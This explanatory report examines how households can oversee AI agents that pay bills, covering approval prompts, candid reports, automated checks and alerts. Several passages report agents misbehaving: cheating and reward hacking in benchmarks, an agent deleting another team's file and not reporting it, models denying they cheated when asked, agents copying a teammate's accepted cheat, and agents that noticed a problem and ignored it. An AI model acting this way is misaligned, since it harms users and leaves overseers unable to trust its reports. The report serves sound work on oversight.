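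Supervised agents avoided the trap more often than people working alone on ten of the websites, equally often on four and less often on two. On a shopping site that slipped an extra item into the basket, everyone supervising an agent avoided paying for it, compared with 70% of people working alone. Each comparison included about 11 people, so only the larger differences are meaningful.

The supervisors' good results were partly due to the choice of agent and the way the researchers counted success. The researchers chose Operator because it had avoided more traps on its own than the five other agents they tested. They also counted stopping the task as a success, and supervisors often stopped when the agent did something unexpected. At home, stopping would protect people from the trap but leave them without the thing they wanted to buy.

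Supervisors also seemed to notice slightly less. They reported no awareness of manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One later went back to the site and realised that the bin bags might have been a smaller size, which they wouldn't have chosen. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess the agent's reasons, for example by assuming it had picked the cheapest product.

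This makes unsuitable purchases particularly hard to catch. A receipt shows the insurance policy the agent bought, but not a better one listed further down the page. Someone who reads every receipt may still never learn that the agent chose badly.

Agents can also record a problem and do nothing about it. When Tang and colleagues tested agents without supervision, one noted a duplicate item in the basket and went on to the checkout. That agent and one other also noted that the consent box for sharing personal data was already ticked, and both left it ticked. In both situations, the agent had the information a supervisor would have needed but finished the task without acting on it. These models are old now, and newer ones may behave better.

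### How often agents get the books wrong

The number of errors that get through depends on how many the agent makes, but there is little public data on error rates for household finances. The nearest tests cover business bookkeeping. DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* describes a test of 19 models on 101 tasks, such as classifying transactions, handling unpaid bills and reconciling accounts. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 66.0%, and GPT-4 scored 19.8%. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* gives a top score of 77.3% for what appears to be another run of the same test. The 11-point difference suggests that the scores depend heavily on how the company ran the test.

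A household shouldn't use these figures to estimate its agent's error rate. Google has since released Gemini 4, and sorting a company's transactions into the right accounting categories requires more judgement than paying a bill. DualEntry also has an interest in the result, because it sells accounting software and its co-founder concludes that AI needs the controls such software provides. Digits, another seller, argues instead that "accuracy was never the bottleneck" and blames moving data between separate systems.

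Tests of single tasks also don't show how errors accumulate. AccountingBench, a test by Penrose Labs, comes closer to showing this because models had to close the books of a real business using one year's financial data. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* takes the results as evidence that popular models were not suited to accurate accounting. That conclusion is also about older models, but long tasks are still harder than short ones because each transaction is another chance for error. If an agent handles 60 transactions a month and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, its chance of a month without errors is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. Over a year, it makes about seven errors on average.

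Some of those errors carry forward. Suppose a household moves $200 a month from savings to its current account, and the agent's budget counts each transfer as income. The budget is $200 too high after the first month and $2,400 too high after a year. Comparing one month with the next won't reveal the error, because every month contains it. The household would catch it by comparing the budget's running total with the money in its accounts, which accountants call reconciliation. This gets easier as the gap grows. But if the agent uses the budget to decide how much the household can spend, the household may overdraw its account before anyone compares the two.

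### When the agent's report is false

A person can compare an agent's report with the bank's records, but many people will read only the report. So it matters how often agents report success without having done the job properly.

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model passes a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat like this on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table gives the scores for eight of the 20 models tested. Those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

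| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts as cheating not only false reports but also tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The storage did have more free space, so someone who checked only that would have been satisfied.

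The range is wide enough that the choice of model probably matters for financial agents too. Customers of Robinhood Agents choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose newest models have some of the lowest rates. But the rates don't predict how often an agent will misreport a bill, because the scenarios may offer many more opportunities to cheat than paying a bill does. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how closely the items resemble everyday tasks.

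Asking an agent whether it did the job properly may not get a truthful answer. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most didn't admit it when asked. A customer who queries a payment is therefore better off asking a question whose answer can be checked outside the conversation. If they ask "Which page of the contract gives the price?" instead of "Was the $60 correct?", they can read the page themselves rather than rely on the agent's reassurance.

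A household could also have one agent check another, but agents can learn to cheat from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

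Vaid's agents were solving problems, not auditing payments, so the results apply only loosely to a household's second agent. Still, those results are a reason to have that agent work from the bills and the bank's records, without seeing the paying agent's notes.

### What a candid report would contain

Suppose an agent reports "All bills paid successfully" in the month when the broadband price goes up. This is true, and no help to the household. A candid report would cover what the agent did, what it assumed, what failed and what it didn't check:

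- Done. Paid $60 to the broadband company from the current account on 3 March. Last month's payment was $45.
- Assumed. The amount on the bill was correct.
- Failed. Couldn't open the contract, because the link in the email had expired.
- Not checked. Whether the contract allows a price increase this year.

Most of the information under "done" is already in the bank statement. From the other lines, the household learns which document to find and what to look for in it. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies asked for this kind of information, such as what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One preferred the list of requirements because the other formats showed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any". Tang and colleagues similarly recommend that agents show which sections of a page they inspected and which options they considered.

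An agent can't report a mistake it hasn't recognised. If it has misread the contract, it will report that $60 is the right price. It can still list the steps it skipped, because that doesn't require knowing whether the payment was right. A "not checked" line may therefore be the most useful part of its report for catching silent errors. Ordinary software could help write that line by logging which documents the agent opened. If the contract isn't among them, the report shouldn't list it as checked.

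The failures need to appear even when nothing left the account, because the statement has no line for a payment that never happened.

An agent that disclosed too much would not help people catch its mistakes. Participants who read Magentic-UI's full record found it wordy and repetitive, and even the improved display overwhelmed some of them. A household with 60 payments a month won't read 60 lists of assumptions, so the agent would have to choose which assumptions to mention, and it could choose wrongly.

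### Whether candour makes people check or relax

A candid report helps people catch the errors it points out. It may also make them less careful about everything else, because they assume the agent would have mentioned any other problem.

Let d be the share of errors that a person catches without the report. With the report, the agent flags a share q of its errors, and the person catches a share a of the flagged errors and a share b of the others. The report increases the detection rate if

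qa + (1 − q)b > d

which, as long as a is larger than b, means that

q > (d − b)/(a − b)

Suppose people catch 40% of errors without a report, close to the programmers' rate, and 90% of the errors the agent flags. The table shows how many errors the agent must flag for the report to help.

| Share of unflagged errors that people still catch | Share of errors the agent must flag |
| --- | --- |
| 40% (no loss of care) | any |
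| 30% | more than 17% |
| 20% | more than 29% |
| 10% | more than 38% |
| 0% (people check only what the agent flags) | more than 44% |

So a report can do harm if the agent flags few of its errors and people come to rely on the flags. An agent that flags one error in four would help people who stay fairly alert but hurt those who stop checking unflagged payments. The 90% figure is also optimistic if the agent flags many correct payments, since people may start to ignore the flags.

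The test of the new Magentic-UI display is the closest evidence on which effect is stronger, but it doesn't settle the question. People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with or without the extra information, so the information may have helped them catch some errors and miss others, or had no effect. The display also combined assumptions, which encourage doubt, with green ticks, which encourage trust, so the results don't show what effect the assumptions would have had without the ticks.

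Participants' comments suggest the assumptions were useful. In the earlier comparison of formats, two people used them to find errors. In the final study, two others became uneasy when the list of assumptions was short or empty, because they suspected it left something out. An account holder should probably be just as uneasy about a report with nothing under "not checked", since even a careful agent takes some things for granted.

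## Approving actions before they happen

Even a report that discloses the mistake reaches the household after the $60 has left its account. With a confirmation prompt, the agent requests the user's approval before acting, so the user can catch a mistake before it costs anything. But the user has to read the prompt, and programmers approve nearly everything their coding agents ask to do.

An approval is meaningful if the person sees what will happen, can judge whether it is right, and would refuse if it were wrong. If the household's agent asks, "Pay $60 to the broadband company?", the prompt shows what will happen. But someone who has forgotten that their contract price is $45 can't judge whether the payment is right, and someone who approves every prompt would have approved $600 too. Both approvals look the same as one from a person who checked the contract.

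The face scan or fingerprint check in ChatGPT Wallet confirms who approved a purchase, which stops a thief or the agent itself from approving one, but it doesn't show that the user read the basket. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. A careless approval creates the same record as a careful one, so it could later look like informed consent.

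### Every purchase, some purchases or none

Requiring users to approve every payment works better for shopping than for recurring bills. A person who asked for running shoes ten minutes ago knows what size and price they had in mind, but someone who set up a recurring bill two years ago may not remember what they agreed to. A bill also goes unpaid if the user doesn't answer the prompt, so requiring approval would probably bring back some of the missed payments that autopay prevents.

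Robinhood makes approval optional, but its defaults differ between products. In May, Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own agents and let those agents make purchases with a virtual credit card. Customers had to opt in to approve each purchase. For trades by Robinhood's newer built-in agents, approval is on by default, according to the company's *Put institutional power to work*. (Roberts describes it as something users can "opt for", which suggests the opposite default.) There is no obvious reason for approval to be the default for trades but not for card purchases.

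Customers who connect their own agent seem to have a weaker safeguard. Robinhood promised in May that these agents would preview trades "when appropriate". Its *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. Approval then appears to depend partly on the agent interpreting an instruction correctly. Misreading instructions is one of the errors that approval should catch, so a switch outside the agent's control would be safer.

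A household could also require approval only for payments above a threshold. OpenAI's plan to let agents buy freely within agreed limits would come close to this, if the agent asks about purchases outside them. A threshold spares people prompts about small payments, but it can miss small losses that add up. In the broadband example, a $100 threshold would never trigger a prompt for the $60 payment, although the household loses $180 in total.

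A threshold based on change would do better here. An agent that asks whenever a bill differs from the previous one by more than 10% would flag a rise from $45 to $60. It would still miss a contract that started at the wrong price, or an insurance policy that renews at last year's price after the household has sold the car.

### How often people approve

The best figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests led to approval fatigue, in which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

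Users approved 97% of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people weren't paying attention, because most requests may have been fine. Let b be the share of requests that are wrong, d the share of wrong requests that the user refuses, and f the share of right requests that they refuse anyway. The share of all requests refused is

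bd + (1 − b)f

Very different users can refuse 3% of requests, as these invented cases show.

| User | Requests that are wrong | Wrong requests refused | Right requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, with a good agent | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Careless, with a poor agent | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| Fussy about the wrong things | 1% | 14% | 2.9% |

To tell these users apart, a researcher has to know which requests were wrong, so Anthropic planted some. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

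That is strong evidence of inattention, at least among people paid to work on somebody else's project. They knew someone was evaluating them but not on what, and they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The drop may reflect fatigue, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

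Users do reject other kinds of requests, including 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends in terms the user can judge, and it comes up less often than a permission prompt. A rejection may also mean that the user wants a small change, not that the plan is wrong, but these users can clearly still say no. A household might similarly pay more attention to one plan for the month's bills than to 20 separate payments.

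### An automated check in place of the user

Anthropic has since replaced most of the prompts. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have defaulted to an automated check that blocks risky actions and allows the rest. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. In the experiment, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its success rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

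The testers refused only 6 commands that the automated check would have let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing to the automated check. A fair comparison would also need the number of harmless commands that each stopped, which Anthropic doesn't give for this experiment.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which method to use, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

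An automated check could help with payments, but it would need different information from a check on commands. A program can tell that deleting a database is dangerous from the command itself, but it can recognise a mistaken $60 broadband payment only by comparing it with the contract or an earlier bill. Where such a comparison is possible, software will probably do it more reliably than a person on their 50th prompt. The user is still needed to say whether they wanted the insurance at all.

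### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

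Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That's plausible, but across all users, only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users have the same mix, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. An agent that runs without approval also does more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt. And the people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

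A financial agent is harder to interrupt than a coding agent. A programmer may be at the screen while the agent writes code, but few people will watch an agent pay bills, and a payment can go through before a person could read the payee's name. A household that turns off approval therefore mostly gives up its chance to stop a payment before the money leaves.

### Habituation over days and weeks

A household may see three approval prompts in a week, far fewer than the dozens a programmer may see in an afternoon. Measuring how much people tire of prompts at that slower pace calls for longitudinal research, and the best of it is on computer security.

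Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated. They recorded people's brain activity and eye movements while showing them security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined over the week but partly recovered between days. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw warnings about privacy permissions as they installed apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance varied.

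Spacing approval prompts out should reduce habituation but probably won't prevent it. Varying their appearance may help too, though a payment prompt can't vary as much as a warning because people need to recognise it as genuine. A household used to approval screens that look different every week might be easier to fool with a fake one.

Prompting users less often also lets through the errors in payments without a prompt. Suppose users catch a share d of all errors when prompted for every payment, and a selective rule limits prompts to payments that contain a share s of the errors. The selective rule catches more errors if users catch more than d/s of the errors in the payments they review. If those payments contain half of all errors, users must catch more than twice the share they caught when prompted for every payment.

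The Claude Code figures suggest that this is possible. If a selective rule kept people catching errors at the 17% rate seen early in a session, they would catch 8.5% of all errors, compared with 5% for people tired from being asked about every action. Both rates are very low, so asking less often is not enough unless the prompt also makes the error easier to see.

### Where to place a confirmation

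Many jobs have several steps, and the agent could ask for confirmation after any of them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where confirmations save the most time.

In the first study, eight people supervised agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. Then they told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight were unhappy about being consulted only at the end.

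The model puts a time on each part of this sequence. Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step i is right, and the agent will next ask after step j. If every step in between is right, the user spends a little time confirming, and the agent continues. If not, the user has to find the first wrong step, m, and the agent has to redo steps m to j, because the model assumes that one error spoils all the later steps. The expected time from step i to the end is

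T(i, j) = C + P·V(j) + Σ qₘ[D + F + R + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, and the symbols mean:

- C: the time to confirm the result at step j.
- P: the chance that all the steps since i are right.
- qₘ: the chance that the first error is at step m.
- D: the time to look through the steps from i + 1 to m.
- F: the time to explain the correction.
- R: the time for the agent to redo steps m to j.
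- V(k): the expected time still needed once the user knows that the first k steps are right, with later confirmations in the best places.

If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, the chance that it gets three steps in a row right is 0.9³, or 72.9%. The chance that its first error is at the third step is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%.

The program starts from the last step, where the user always confirms, and works backwards. At each step it tries every possible place for the next confirmation and keeps the one with the shortest expected time. Confirmations end up closer together where the agent is unreliable or its work is slow to redo, and further apart where checking takes a long time.

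Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on 48 people, mostly regular users of AI. A simulated agent filled a shopping basket, edited images and played a cooking game. Each task had 8 to 16 steps, with planted errors. Everyone did each task once with the model's confirmations and once with a single confirmation at the end.

The extra confirmations cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less, and those with late errors took 4.5% more. Users spent 38% less time on each confirmation because they had fewer steps to consider, and 39 of the 48 preferred the model's arrangement.

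This is good evidence that a check in the middle can save time when agents make many mistakes. To calculate where to place the confirmations, the researchers set the agent's accuracy at 87.5% to 93% per step, so it would finish only about a third of these tasks without an error. Their model would place far fewer confirmations for an agent that is right 99% of the time. Participants met an error in six of their seven trials, so they had good reason to read the prompts. The experiment therefore can't show what happens after a hundred prompts with nothing wrong. It also compared the model only with a single confirmation at the end, so a simpler rule, such as asking once halfway, might have done as well.

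Participants also expected confirmation requests at different times than the model made them. They considered shopping trivial and expected few requests, though agents often fail at it.

### An example with household bills

Zhou and colleagues include only time in their model, and redoing a step in their tasks means waiting for the agent. A household that has paid the wrong amount has to get its money back from a company, which takes much longer. The researchers suggest adding money and risk to the model, and requiring confirmation for high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is.

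Suppose an agent handles the month's bills in three steps. It reads the bills and lists the amounts due, moves the total from savings to the current account, and pays the bills. The household reads its bank statement at the end of the month anyway and catches any remaining errors then. The table gives invented figures for how often each error occurs and how many minutes the household spends fixing it.

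| Error | Share of months | Caught before the transfer | Caught before payment | Caught after payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong amount on the list | 5% | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Wrong transfer from savings | 1% | | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Payment goes through twice | 1% | | | 60 minutes |

Without any prompt, the household spends an average of 0.05 × 60 + 0.01 × 30 + 0.01 × 60 = 3.9 minutes a month fixing errors. An approval takes 2 minutes if the person does it properly. If they then catch every error made so far, the monthly totals are:

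| When the agent asks for approval | Average time per month |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 3.90 minutes |
| After listing the amounts | 3.00 minutes |
| Just before paying | 2.88 minutes |
| At both points | 4.73 minutes |

The best time to ask the user for approval is just before the payment because, unlike a transfer between the household's own accounts, a payment isn't easy to reverse. Asking twice is worse than not asking at all. Approval can't catch the duplicate payment, because it happens afterwards.

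These figures change if the person misses errors. Approval before payment saves 3.02 minutes a month if the person catches every error, so a two-minute approval is worthwhile only if they catch at least 66% of the errors. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, spending two minutes on approval saves only 25 seconds.

A reflexive tap takes only three seconds, though, so even careless approval saves time overall. But people who have approved every payment may feel they have already checked them and skip the monthly statement. If an uncaught error repeats for a year, the household loses much more than an hour's work is worth.

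Approval is also less worthwhile when the agent makes fewer errors. If it lists a wrong amount in only 1% of months, a perfect check before payment saves 0.82 minutes on average, less than the approval takes. The household would then do better to approve only in months when something has changed, if most of the errors occur in those months.

### Making people think first

Designers can also try to make people think about each request. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually weakens the attention and skill that supervision requires. They list remedies, many from earlier research on automation, but give no effect sizes.

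One remedy is for the person to record their own view before seeing the agent's. For example, the agent could ask, "What should the broadband bill be?" before it shows the $60. Someone who answers "$45" will notice the difference, and anyone who has no idea will learn that they need the contract to judge the payment. When the stakes are high, the agent could also ask a question such as "What would change your mind?" It could also offer several options instead of a single action to accept or reject.

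Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test of forced reflection in *To Trust or to Think*. They had 199 people choose ingredient substitutions to cut the carbohydrates in meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These arrangements significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but didn't eliminate it.

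People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike such designs. That dislike could determine whether they work for payments, because an annoyed customer can turn approval off, as Robinhood allows, or move to an agent that doesn't require it.

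Forced reflection may also become less effective with repetition, like any other prompt. The meal study couldn't show whether this happens over weeks, because participants made their choices in a single session. If the agent asks "What does this approval rest on?" before every payment, many people will be typing "ok" by the second week. Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving such questions for high-stakes moments, which seems right but only works if the agent can identify those moments.

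Recording one's own view suits household bills because the answer rarely changes. The household can enter the agreed price, such as $45, once when it signs the contract, so the person does most of the thinking while well informed. Software can then compare every bill with that figure and ask for approval only when they differ. This works less well for shopping and trading, where each decision is new.

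Mitchell and colleagues also recommend displays that direct attention to what matters. They suggest batch review as well, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together. For bills, that could be one screen a month with the unusual amounts at the top. Highlighting the wrong items could backfire, since people may ignore everything else. Green ticks beside an agent's wrong answers may have had this effect in the Magentic-UI study.

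### What a payment prompt should show

For the broadband bill, a good prompt might read: "Pay $60 to the broadband company? This is $15 more than last month. You expected $45. I haven't opened the contract. Payment is due on Friday, and you can't cancel it once it's sent." The prompt would have buttons to pay, wait, or open the contract.

Nobody appears to have tested such a prompt with real payments. Some of its elements have support from other settings.

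| Element | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Payee, amount and account | ChatGPT Wallet shows the items, total and card, but there is no public test of how many errors users catch |
| Change since the last payment | Untested for payments |
| Amount the person expected | Deciding first reduced over-reliance in the meal study |
| What the agent assumed or didn't check | Tested together with green ticks in the Magentic-UI study, with no gain in wrong answers caught |
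| Due date, and whether the payment can be undone | Untested |
| Choices other than yes or no | Mitchell and colleagues recommend offering alternatives, without a measured effect |
| Varied appearance | Slowed habituation to security warnings over three weeks |
| Timing before later steps depend on an error | Saved time in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, mostly with early errors |

The expected amount is probably the most useful addition. The due date also helps, because someone who is unsure may approve the payment just to avoid a late fee. If they can see that it isn't due until Friday, they are more likely to look for the contract.

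Users would soon stop reading a prompt this long if it appeared for every payment. When the bill is for the expected amount and the payee is the usual one, the agent could pay without asking and list the payment in its next report.

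## Keeping people informed through alerts, summaries and reviews

People are informed about an account when their knowledge of it is accurate and current enough for them to act in time. They don't need to know the balance to the penny. For example, someone is informed about a routine broadband payment if they know that the company will take $60 on Friday and that the price should be $45. If the agent puts those facts in a report or email that nobody opens, the household knows no more than before.

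Alerts can fail to inform most of the people who receive them. *Using AI and Behavioral Finance to Cope With Limited Attention* (Ben-David, Mintz and Sade, 2020) reports an experiment with 39,607 users of Mint, an American budgeting app. The researchers randomly assigned users to receive either no emails or one of three versions of a warning, which Mint sent when its software predicted that a user was likely to overdraw their account in the coming week. Over four months, only about 30% of recipients opened any of the emails, and no more than 2.5% clicked through to the app.

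The emails still helped, perhaps because some people learned enough from the subject line. A week after the first reminder, people who got Mint's usual email had paid 5.3% fewer overdraft fees than people who got no email. Simplified versions cut fees by about 9%. Over the four months, the usual email saved recipients an average of $9.33, and the best simplified one saved $25.16.

### Overdraft alerts in the UK

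The largest experiments on financial alerts also concern overdrafts. UK customers can have an arranged overdraft, a credit line with an agreed limit. If a payment would take them past that limit, the bank may allow it as an unarranged overdraft, or refuse it and charge a fee for the unpaid item.

Earlier attempts to keep customers informed had little effect. From 2008, the major banks sent customers a yearly summary of their charges, but the FCA found that these summaries had no effect on overdraft charges, balances or switching between banks. Later the banks offered text alerts, but fewer than 10% of customers signed up. Charges fell among those who did, but people often sign up after an expensive overdraft, when they may be changing other habits too.

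*Sending out an SMS* (Grubb, Nieboer and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments that avoided this problem. In 2017 and 2018, two major banks automatically enrolled random samples of customers in alerts and compared them with control groups. The experiments covered 1.1 million customers. Fewer than 10% of those enrolled opted out, even at the bank where they could do so just by replying to a text.

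Just-in-time alerts went out when an account entered overdraft or a payment was about to fail. Customers could then avoid the charge by moving money the same day. Early warnings went out when the balance fell below a threshold such as £100. The table shows some of the results from *Two Studies of Overdraft Alerts* (Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues, 2018).

| Alert | Customers | Monthly charge in the control group | Change |
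| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just in time, arranged overdraft | Bank 1 | £5.80 | −7.6% |
| Just in time, arranged overdraft | Bank 2 | £7.93 | −3.9% |
| Just in time, unarranged overdraft or unpaid item | Bank 2, with an arranged overdraft | £2.38 | −15% |
| Just in time, unarranged overdraft or unpaid item | Bank 2, without an arranged overdraft | £2.54 | −18% |
| Early warning, arranged overdraft | Bank 1 | £5.80 | −0.5% (not significant) |
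| Early warning, arranged overdraft | Bank 2 | £7.93 | −2.5% |
| Early warning, unarranged overdraft | Bank 1, without an arranged overdraft | £4.23 | −4.6% |
| Early warning, unarranged overdraft | Bank 2, without an arranged overdraft | £2.43 | −0.4% (not significant) |

The journal article on the experiments, by Grubb, Kelly and colleagues (2024), gives slightly different final figures. Just-in-time alerts cut charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items by 17% to 19%, and charges for arranged overdrafts by 4% to 8%. Across the UK, these reductions would save customers £170 million to £240 million a year. Adding early warnings brought no statistically significant benefit, though the data don't rule out a worthwhile one.

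The alerts worked mainly because people had money elsewhere, so customers without savings had less to gain. Every ten just-in-time alerts led to about five extra logins. Roughly a quarter of alerts led to a transfer, averaging £465, while spending fell by only about £4 per alert. *Time to act* (Adams, Grubb and colleagues, 2018) found that, at one bank, arranged overdraft alerts cut charges by 23% for people who rarely paid them. The heaviest users saved nothing and still paid more than £27 a month.

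Customers also learned little about prices. In a phone survey at the end of the trials, no more than 11% of any group could say what a one-day unarranged overdraft of £50 would cost, although both banks charged flat fees. The alerts gave people enough information about their balance to avoid a charge that day, but not to judge whether the charge was fair.

Alerts about an agent's mistakes would probably work less well than overdraft alerts. A bank knows for certain when a balance drops below zero, the customer knows how to fix it, and the fee gives them a reason to act quickly. When an agent mistakenly pays $60 for broadband, the software may not detect the error, and the customer has to find the contract to check. The trial of unarranged overdraft alerts lasted only about two months, because a new rule then required banks to send them to everyone, so it can't show whether people would eventually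 have started to ignore the alerts.

### Reminders without news, and reminders that backfire

A message can change behaviour even if it contains no information about the person's account. *Limited and Varying Consumer Attention* (Stango and Zinman, 2011) studied the bank records of 7,448 Americans who had agreed to receive occasional online surveys. Some surveys included questions about overdrafts, such as whether the person had overdraft protection. People didn't know a survey's topics before they started it, so chance largely determined which survey takers got these questions.

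When a person took a survey that mentioned overdrafts, their chance of paying an overdraft fee that month fell by 3.7 percentage points, from about 30%. Repeated surveys had a cumulative effect that lasted up to two years. People avoided fees by making fewer debit card payments when their balance was low and by cancelling automatic withdrawals. Thinking about fees seems to have led some of them to take back control of payments they had automated.

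But drawing attention to one bill can increase fees elsewhere. *Side Effects of Nudging* (Medina, 2021) tested reminders about credit card payments on a financial management platform in Brazil. The reminders cut late-payment fees by 14% but raised overdraft fees by 9%. An earlier version of the study, *Selective Attention in Consumer Finance* (2020), reported that 31% of the users who avoided a late card payment incurred an overdraft fee instead. In the final version, total fees rose by 5% for people with a history of overdrafts and fell by 15% for everyone else.

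These people made the payment they were reminded about, and some ended up worse off because the reminder covered the bill but not the account they would pay it from. A better message might read: "Your $200 card payment is due on Friday. Paying it from your current account would overdraw the account by $50." An agent with access to both accounts could write that message, but a card company usually can't see the current account.

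### How quickly attention fades

An ordinary monthly bill has a small and brief effect. Gilbert and Graff Zivin used smart meter data from 10,826 Californian households to study electricity use after each bill. Households used 0.6% to 1% less electricity in the first week of a new billing cycle than in the rest of the month, which saved them about 20 cents at the average price they paid.

Electricity use then rose until about the 20th day, when it dipped slightly. Payment was due on the 19th day, so some people may have looked at the bill again to pay it. If so, autopay removes the second reminder.

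The households that seemed to rely most on air conditioning cut their use by 1.2%, compared with 0.3% for those that relied on it least. People may respond more when they can do something obvious right away. The researchers couldn't tell who had read the bill, so the response among those who did may be larger.

A few survey questions had an effect for up to two years, while a bill's effect faded within three weeks. One possible reason is that saving electricity takes a new decision every hot afternoon, whereas cancelling an automatic withdrawal takes only one. If so, an account holder who has just read an alert will probably benefit more from a single action with a lasting effect, such as giving the agent the agreed broadband price, than from resolving to watch the account closely.

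### Avoiding bad news

Some people stop looking at their accounts when they expect bad news, which economists call the ostrich effect. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied daily logins to retirement accounts in 2007 and 2008. Logins fell by 9.5% after the stock market went down, and people also looked less when the market was volatile. But investors who held only bonds looked more when shares fell, which suggests that people log in partly to enjoy good news.

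*The Ostrich in Us* (2025) reports a similar pattern in everyday bank accounts. People log in more when they have more cash than usual and when income arrives. They log in less when their balance goes below zero, and even less as the overdraft grows.

This is a problem for oversight because an agent's most expensive mistakes also lower the balance. An account holder may stop looking just after a duplicate rent payment has emptied the account. A robo-adviser's customers are less likely to look after a market fall, and those who do may blame the market for a loss that the software caused. But more attention isn't always better. Sicherman and colleagues point out that investors who look away in a falling market can't sell in a panic.

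An alert partly overcomes the ostrich effect because the message itself contains the bad news. The UK alerts prompted people to check their accounts when they would otherwise tend to avoid looking. Of the few customers who opted out, 27% to 40% did so mainly to avoid irritation, anxiety or embarrassment.

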